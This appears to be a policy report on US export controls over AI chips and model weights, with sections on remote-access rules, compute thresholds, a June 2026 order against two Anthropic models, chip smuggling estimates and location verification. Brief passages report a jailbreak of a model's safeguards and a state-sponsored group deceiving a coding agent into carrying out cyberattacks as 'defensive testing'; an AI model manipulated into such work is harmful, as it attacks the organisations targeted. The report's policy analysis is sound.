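The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distanced itself from its own rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If they did, the disagreement matters for enforcement because BIS will decide the license applications.

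John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had used for years. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed it to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

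China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17 if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and objected that Washington was interfering in China's trade with other countries. Chen Hong of East China Normal University called the rule hasty and the product of power struggles between US departments (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but BIS's press release gives some support to the claim about power struggles.

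The immediate effect on companies is paperwork and uncertainty. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises both lenders and operators to check whether a data center's customers are Chinese-owned, even in allied countries. This matters to lenders because an operator that loses a large Chinese tenant in February may struggle to repay its loans.

### The Remote Access Security Act

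Congress had been working on a clearer legal basis for such controls. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored it, and two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports and transfers, using licenses and penalties, so it would not have to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of hardware. BIS could also, in principle, write rules for Chinese customers of data centers in the United States.

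The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because BIS thought it needed the new authority. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The requirement for a seller who ships chips to a data center is the easiest part to defend legally, since a shipment is plainly an export. An operator that has held its chips for two years and signs a new customer could argue more convincingly that it has transferred nothing.

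Congress may settle the matter through another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Eastland reports that the act, part of the pending defense bill, includes provisions against Chinese companies remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, supports those provisions.

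## Limits on exporting AI models

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent advanced chips could still benefit from an AI model that someone else has trained. It could steal the model's weights or use the model over the internet as an ordinary customer. In January 2025, US regulators published a control on exporting weights. In June 2026, they ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models.

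### Why a cap on copies protects little

Model weights are a file that can be copied, whereas a chip can be in only one place at a time and eventually wears out. BIS warned that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, and that a terrorist group with one copy might have the model's full abilities permanently. Even a lawful owner can make more copies without importing anything, so BIS could not keep a running total as it planned to do for chips.

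Suppose ten foreign data centers store a model, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights to a thief in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 18 percent. A cap of five sites would reduce it to about 10 percent, and so would security measures that halved the risk at all ten. One theft gives the thief the whole model, whereas a smuggler who diverts a shipment of chips gets only that shipment. A cap also does nothing about careless sites, and one site with a 20 percent chance of theft is riskier than ten with 2 percent each.

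The thief still needs chips to run the model. Chip controls can therefore limit how much use an adversary gets from stolen weights.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS put model weights on the control list under the code 4E091. Exporters would need a license to send the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are not public) to any country if training the model had taken 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS would presume approval for exports to the 18 allies and denial for exports everywhere else. The threshold limited how powerful an exported model could be but did not cap the number of copies a company could send.

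The control also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US rules. If a French developer trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris, it would need a US license to send the weights to an Indian company.

BIS counted fine-tuning as well as the original training. In the regulation's simplified example, training takes six operations per weight for each piece of data:

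operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

By this formula, a model with 1 trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens of text. BIS also tried to stop developers from training a small model on a large one's answers to stay under the threshold. If more than a tenth of the training operations used data from a single unpublished model, the developer had to count the operations that went into that model as well.

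Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could receive controlled weights without a license anywhere except the D:5 countries and Macau, if the storage site met some of the rule's security standards. So an American developer could store its best model at Microsoft's data center in India but not at an Indian company's. BIS also let American and allied companies give their foreign employees access to the weights.

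### The exemptions for open models

BIS exempted models whose developers had published the weights. It judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, since small research groups and companies use open models to study safety and to build products such as translation software. It knew of no open model that had reached 10²⁶ operations. Anyone could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the current threshold, whichever was higher.

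BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would steal a model if they could download a better one. To set the cutoff, it asked how many operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on common benchmarks. If the answer was 4 × 10²⁶, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer need a license. The number would not come down as training methods improved, so the effective threshold could only rise.

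The open models of 2025 would probably not have raised the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that July, has 1 trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the threshold.

The effect of its successor, Kimi K3, is harder to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the model, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Its training would have passed 10²⁶ operations after 6 trillion tokens if it used all its weights for every token, but only after about 120 trillion if it used a twentieth of them. In the second case, the threshold would probably have stayed where it was.

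Efficient open models therefore expose a flaw in the exemption. BIS wanted to exempt closed models that were weaker than open ones, but the regulation compared the number of operations used to train them. If developers could match Kimi K3 with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a weaker closed model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10²⁶ would still need a license.

Models with similar scores on general benchmarks can also differ in dangerous skills. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment that tested whether models could exploit 41 recent software vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. A closed model could match Kimi K3 on general benchmarks, and so fall outside the control, but still be a much better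 hacking tool.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

BIS chose training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing evidence that models of a given design improve when trained with more computing power. Developers also decide how much computing power to use before they start training, so they would know by then whether they would need a license. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign companies, and it expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier.

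The number of operations used to train a model becomes a less reliable proxy for its capability as designs and methods change. Kimi K2 is much better at programming than the original GPT-4, although outside analysts usually estimate that GPT-4 took about seven times as many operations to train. BIS acknowledged that closed developers' unpublished methods got more capability out of the same computing power, and said it would consider better measures. Even if no open model raises the threshold, it therefore lets through more capable models each year.

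The operation count also leaves out safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they have the same count. The company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for cyberdefense.

### Why BIS left apps and interfaces free

BIS put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to a model and receive answers. It wanted people everywhere to benefit from advanced models while the developers kept the weights. Developers usually build in safeguards against tasks such as making weapons, and someone who has the weights can remove them more easily.

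Safeguards do not always work. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations, after tricking the model into treating the work as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that a small number of the attacks succeeded. A control on model weights would not have prevented this, because the attackers did not need the weights. But Anthropic detected the campaign, and detection would have been much harder if the group had been running a stolen copy of the model on its own machines.

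Customers can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. It later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

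Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak".

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the government's case as told by David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed some software flaws and produced one demonstration of an attack. It said every other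 model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the open model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. If the tests were right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers.

### What the letter controlled, and on what authority

The order was a private letter to one company, like the one on Nvidia's H20. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was new because it treated the model itself as a controlled item, not only its weights or source code, and treated use of the model over the internet as an export.

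Lutnick relied on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The regulation names particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and Germans.

In its earlier advice on cloud services, Commerce also said that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's question "releases" a model, since the user never sees its weights or code. Commerce could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. But under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a release, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from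 it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. He also thinks some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are arguably controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block such answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

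### How the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He lifted the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

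Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that detects dangerous requests, to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong.

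Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping develop a voluntary standard for the industry. In the Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

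### A private order and a published threshold

| | Weight control of January 2025 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, with exemptions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What needed a license | Exporting the weights | Any access by a foreign person |
| Companies from allied countries | Exempt if they met security standards | Not exempt |
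| Foreign employees of US companies | Exempt | Not exempt at first |
| Time to prepare | Four months | None |

The order's main advantage was speed. If a safeguard fails and the danger is real, the government cannot spend months writing a rule. The 2025 threshold would not have helped with Fable 5 anyway, because it did not cover use through an app.

But other developers could not tell from the letter what would trigger a similar order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order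 and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A published threshold would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too, and companies could have challenged it before it took effect.

As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish them in a control list category reserved for newly controlled items. However, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that administration officials finalized a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but did not publish it.

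### The rules on model weights now

Since BIS removed the 2025 control in November 2026, the control list has had no entry for model weights, regardless of how many operations were used to train the model. Holland & Knight confirms that the removal also covers weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips.

Exporters still may not supply forbidden users such as foreign military intelligence services, and the January 2026 China rule still limits sharing the weights of models trained on rented H200s. BIS could also send another letter like the one to Anthropic, although its authority to control access is disputed. The Remote Access Security Act would give that authority a firmer basis if Congress passed it.

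An American developer can send the weights of its best model to a Malaysian company's data center without a license, as long as the developer has no reason to suspect a forbidden user or use. The data center needs a license for even one new server of advanced chips, but no US export rule requires it to protect the weights to a particular standard.

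## Counting chips and checking conditions

Under the rules of November 2026, BIS licenses every advanced chip bound for some countries. In the other countries, it needs to know who rents the chips. Companies that profit from the sales hold most of this information.

| Design | What BIS needs to know | Who has the information | Why they might misreport it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity cap | How many chips each country or owner has on a given date | Chipmakers, server makers, customs offices, owners | A seller over the limit loses the sale, and an owner who resold chips illegally has a crime to hide |
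| Security condition | Whether a site's guards, staff, networks and customer checks still meet the standard | The operator and the assessor it hires | The operator could lose its supply of chips |
| Rental threshold | How much computing power each customer uses, and who owns the customer | The cloud operator, and sometimes only the customer | Both lose business if BIS refuses a license |

All of this information goes out of date. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS planned to count chips from purchase orders and licenses, so its totals would have been most accurate on the day of sale. A data center can replace its guards after passing an inspection, and a cloud company's customers change every day.

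Public data show how hard it is to count chips after the sale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 percent to specific buildings, though it looked just for large sites. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the group corrected an error that had inflated its total by about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 percent. The error was larger than the group's central estimate of all the computing power ever smuggled into China. BIS can demand sales records that outsiders never see, but even a small error in a worldwide count could hide a lot of smuggling.

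### How many chips reach China

The first detailed estimate appeared in June 2025, when CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Part of the evidence was 132 listings for controlled chips that CNAS found on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

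Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's total AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second method, it estimated the number of dealers in China and multiplied by how much each one sells. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000, and Epoch AI blended the two.

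The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose 150,000 of the chips in the known cases reached China. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the true total would be 600,000. It would be about 190,000 if they find 80 percent, and 1.5 million if they find 10 percent. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90 percent of the listed computing power, but no court has established how many chips went to China in either case.

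| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Its estimate and Epoch AI's are fairly close on the number of smuggled chips, at 378,000 and 466,000. They differ mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were Nvidia's fast Blackwell models. The estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI also used parts of the CNAS method to count dealers.

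Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Some of those servers may have contained no controlled chips, but the estimate also excludes any chips that reached China by other routes.

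Researchers can also trace individual shipments, though these add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its totals are a minimum.

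### The Super Micro servers

The largest criminal case concerns servers from an American manufacturer that press reports identify as Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and signed statements that it would use them itself. Prosecutors say the buyer sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

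The buyer's statement about who would use the servers was the first safeguard to fail. Prosecutors say the insiders at the manufacturer who vouched for the buyer also helped prepare the false papers. When the manufacturer sent auditors in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, and later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can miss replicas, but could detect them by having the servers run a calculation.

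The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. According to the indictment, he lied to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty and that the manager was still a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme. In November, Singapore said it was also investigating the company and complained of limited cooperation, a complaint Super Micro disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

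Smaller orders can escape notice more easily. In a separate Singapore case, police say two companies acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions over about nine months, after another firm allegedly misled Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* notes that the authorities do not claim every server had Nvidia chips. If each server held eight Nvidia chips, the average transaction would have included only about 180.

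### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth $4.6 billion. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment equal to about 86,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none reached China.

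Megaspeed denies any illicit trade. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports the company's claim that US and Malaysian officials and Nvidia all inspected it and found no wrongdoing. Inspectors may find nothing wrong at a site even if its owner has diverted chips, because the diverted chips are elsewhere. To notice a gap of 50,000 chips, they have to count the chips at every site and compare the total with the import records.

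Indonesian police found no chips when they raided a subsidiary of Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said the racks looked as if they had never been unpacked. He said investigators believed much of the company's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China.

The main failure in the Megaspeed case was in tracking chips after the sale. Before November 2026, a company headquartered in Singapore needed no US license to bring these chips into Malaysia unless its ultimate parent was in a country such as China. BIS therefore had no running total of Megaspeed's purchases. Whether Megaspeed needed a license depended on who owned it, and C4ADS found a network of owners who may have Chinese ties.

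A country cap might have exposed Megaspeed sooner. Even if all 136,000 chips had been H100s, they would have totaled 2.15 billion TPP, more than the AI Diffusion Rule's caps for Malaysia and Indonesia combined. The company would have needed licenses long before it reached that total.

BIS was also slow to act on what it knew. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) says Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, seventeen months later, after criticism from lawmakers and the Treasury Secretary.

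Nvidia's own list may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting its chips. Malaysiakini says Megaspeed reportedly bought Nvidia chips until February 2026, eight months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. Server makers also sell Nvidia's chips, so a customer that Nvidia refuses can try another supplier. The Entity List covers all of these suppliers, and Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS will review applications to supply the company under a presumption of denial. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments' statement announced no criminal charges.

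### Checking where a chip is

A replica server or an empty rack cannot prove its identity over a network, but a working chip can. The check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in the chip and keeps the matching public key.
2. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
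4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number keeps anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The signal has to go there and back, so the formula divides by two:

greatest distance = delay × speed of the signal ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Johor, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light. Signals in optical fiber travel a third slower and rarely take a straight route, so the chip is probably much closer than 300 kilometers.

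A fast answer proves that the hardware holding the key was within that distance at that moment. If a smuggler leaves a relay in Johor and takes the chip to Shenzhen, the relay has to forward each number to the chip and wait for the signature, and the delay reveals that the chip is elsewhere. To succeed, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in another machine near the server.

A slow response proves very little, because a busy network can delay the response of a nearby chip. A missing response doesn't prove wrongdoing either. If 2 percent of the chips in a group of 100,000 are switched off or under repair at any time, 2,000 will fail to respond for legitimate reasons, and someone has to find out why. The method is also too coarse near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a 300-kilometer limit could not show which side of the border a chip was on. Nor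 does a response show who is using the chip. A chip in Johor responds in the same way whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese weapons laboratory.

Nvidia's recent data center chips already have keys of this kind. In December 2025 the company described optional software that lets owners monitor their chips, including their location. An honest operator can use it to show that its chips are in place, but a smuggler won't install it.

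The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, controlled chips would need a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved elsewhere or that someone had tampered with it. A compulsory check could have revealed the Super Micro replicas within hours. The requirement would do less about the millions of chips already sold, unless their owners agreed to install new software.

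### Chips that report or limit their own use

Engineers have proposed going further and building chips that measure their work or stop without permission. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates how close such ideas are to use, along with simpler ways of monitoring a data center:

| Method | What it shows | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Chips and hours each customer uses | Usable now | Covers one provider at a time |
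| Power monitoring | Rough amount of computing at a site | Usable now for coarse checks | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a customer is training AI | Usable now with cooperative operators | Nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work |
| Customer identity checks | Who the customer is and who owns it | Near term | A refused customer can split its work among providers |
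| Metering built into the chip | Number of operations performed | Needs research | No working prototype |

In one design for on-chip metering, the chip holds a usage allowance that shrinks with every calculation. Once the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new license. BIS would therefore keep control over chips after they were exported, and a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. The design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

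Another design puts a separate processor inside a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect physically, but nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option uses the operation and power counters that H100s already have. Engineers built these counters to find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's control software could interfere with them.

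Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, the system would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so the 2026 rules have to work without it.

Buyers may also refuse such chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. An attacker who learned to use a kill switch could disable an honest customer's data center.

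### Power use and billing records

Malaysia has chosen simpler methods. In March 2025, its trade minister told the Financial Times that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country. But importers did not need one, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026), so Malaysia could not tell from permits alone how many chips it had.

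The government moved to fill this gap in November 2026, when the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials can compare the two figures. Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia imply about 2.3 kilowatts per B300, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a Malaysian data center that declares 10,000 B300s should use about 23 megawatts when busy. If it never uses more than 14 megawatts, about 4,000 chips may be missing.

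The chips may also be idle, so low power use is a reason to visit but doesn't prove a crime. An operator could also run other equipment to hide that chips are missing. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly identifies AI training. Still, the check is cheap because electricity companies already meter their customers, and they have no reason to help conceal smuggling.

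Power use is much less helpful for enforcing the American rental threshold of 758 H100s. The 223 B300s that exceed it would use about half a megawatt, too little to notice in the power bill of a 100-megawatt site. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite surveillance reliably finds data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

BIS has to rely on billing records instead. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so an operator can compare a named customer's use with the 12 million TPP limit. But a Chinese company that splits its rentals among unrelated operators stays below the limit in each operator's records. To detect this, BIS would need to combine the records and recognize that different company names belonged to one owner. Public data cannot identify these customers, since Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not who uses them.

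The exemption for recommender systems is even harder to check. Ansari reports that in tests, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. At that rate, it would misjudge 500 of every 10,000 jobs. BIS also needs to know whether a customer's model ranks videos or writes text, which is more specific than whether a job is AI training.

### What BIS can inspect

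Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026, and each year's budget has to cover export controls on every kind of product. Megaspeed alone imported Nvidia hardware worth almost 20 times the 2026 budget.

A large amount of computing power is in places where BIS cannot easily check it. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. If those shares hold for the world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents, about 3.6 million are elsewhere. Operators could divide these into about 4,700 groups of 758, just above the rental threshold. The real number of sites is probably much smaller, because large companies concentrate their chips, but each site may have hundreds of customers.

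BIS has had some success. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, the government has charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and fines across export control cases have reached new highs. But these cases came after the chips had moved. BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision thirteen months later, while smugglers kept setting up new companies. BIS inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local police, and it needs similar cooperation from other governments.

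BIS has a small staff, so it assigns some of the work to others. Sellers must now investigate their customers, an independent laboratory tests H200s bound for China, and an outside assessor would have checked data centers under the AI Diffusion Rule. The Super Micro case shows the weakness of relying on sellers, since prosecutors say some of the seller's own people took part in the scheme.

### Are caps easier to enforce?

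Supporters of caps often say that counting chips is easier than judging whether a data center is secure. This is true when the chips are sold, because few companies design advanced AI chips and TSMC makes almost all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government could follow each new chip from the factory, but that finding chips already in hidden sites becomes impossible much sooner. BIS can also use its own license records to count exports under the 50 percent cap on sales to China.

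A country cap is harder to enforce because it limits the chips located in a country, not just those sold to it. Suppose BIS has licensed 49,900 H100s for Malaysia, the most the AI Diffusion Rule allowed, and smugglers move 10,000 of them to China. BIS's records still show Malaysia at its cap, so BIS turns away the next honest buyer, and it has no record of the 10,000 chips in China. To correct the total, BIS would have to visit the sites or verify the chips' locations, as it would to enforce a condition against theft.

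Epoch AI's estimates suggest such errors could be large. Smuggled computing power equal to 660,000 H100s is 13 times the country cap in the AI Diffusion Rule. It is also more than three-quarters of the 850,000 H200s that CNAS thought Nvidia could sell to China under the 50 percent cap, and none of it counts toward that cap.

Better tracking of resale would help. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies. These companies would report to BIS, and digital shipping records would reduce document fraud. The plan would make it harder to repack servers in transit, though a buyer could still resell them after delivery.

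Even when the count is poor, a cap lets officials ask a question that has a clear answer. If a company has imported 136,000 chips and can show only 86,000, officials can ask it to produce the other 50,000. Customer checks rarely give such a clear answer, because an operator can have complete and correct files on a customer and still not know whom that customer is working for.
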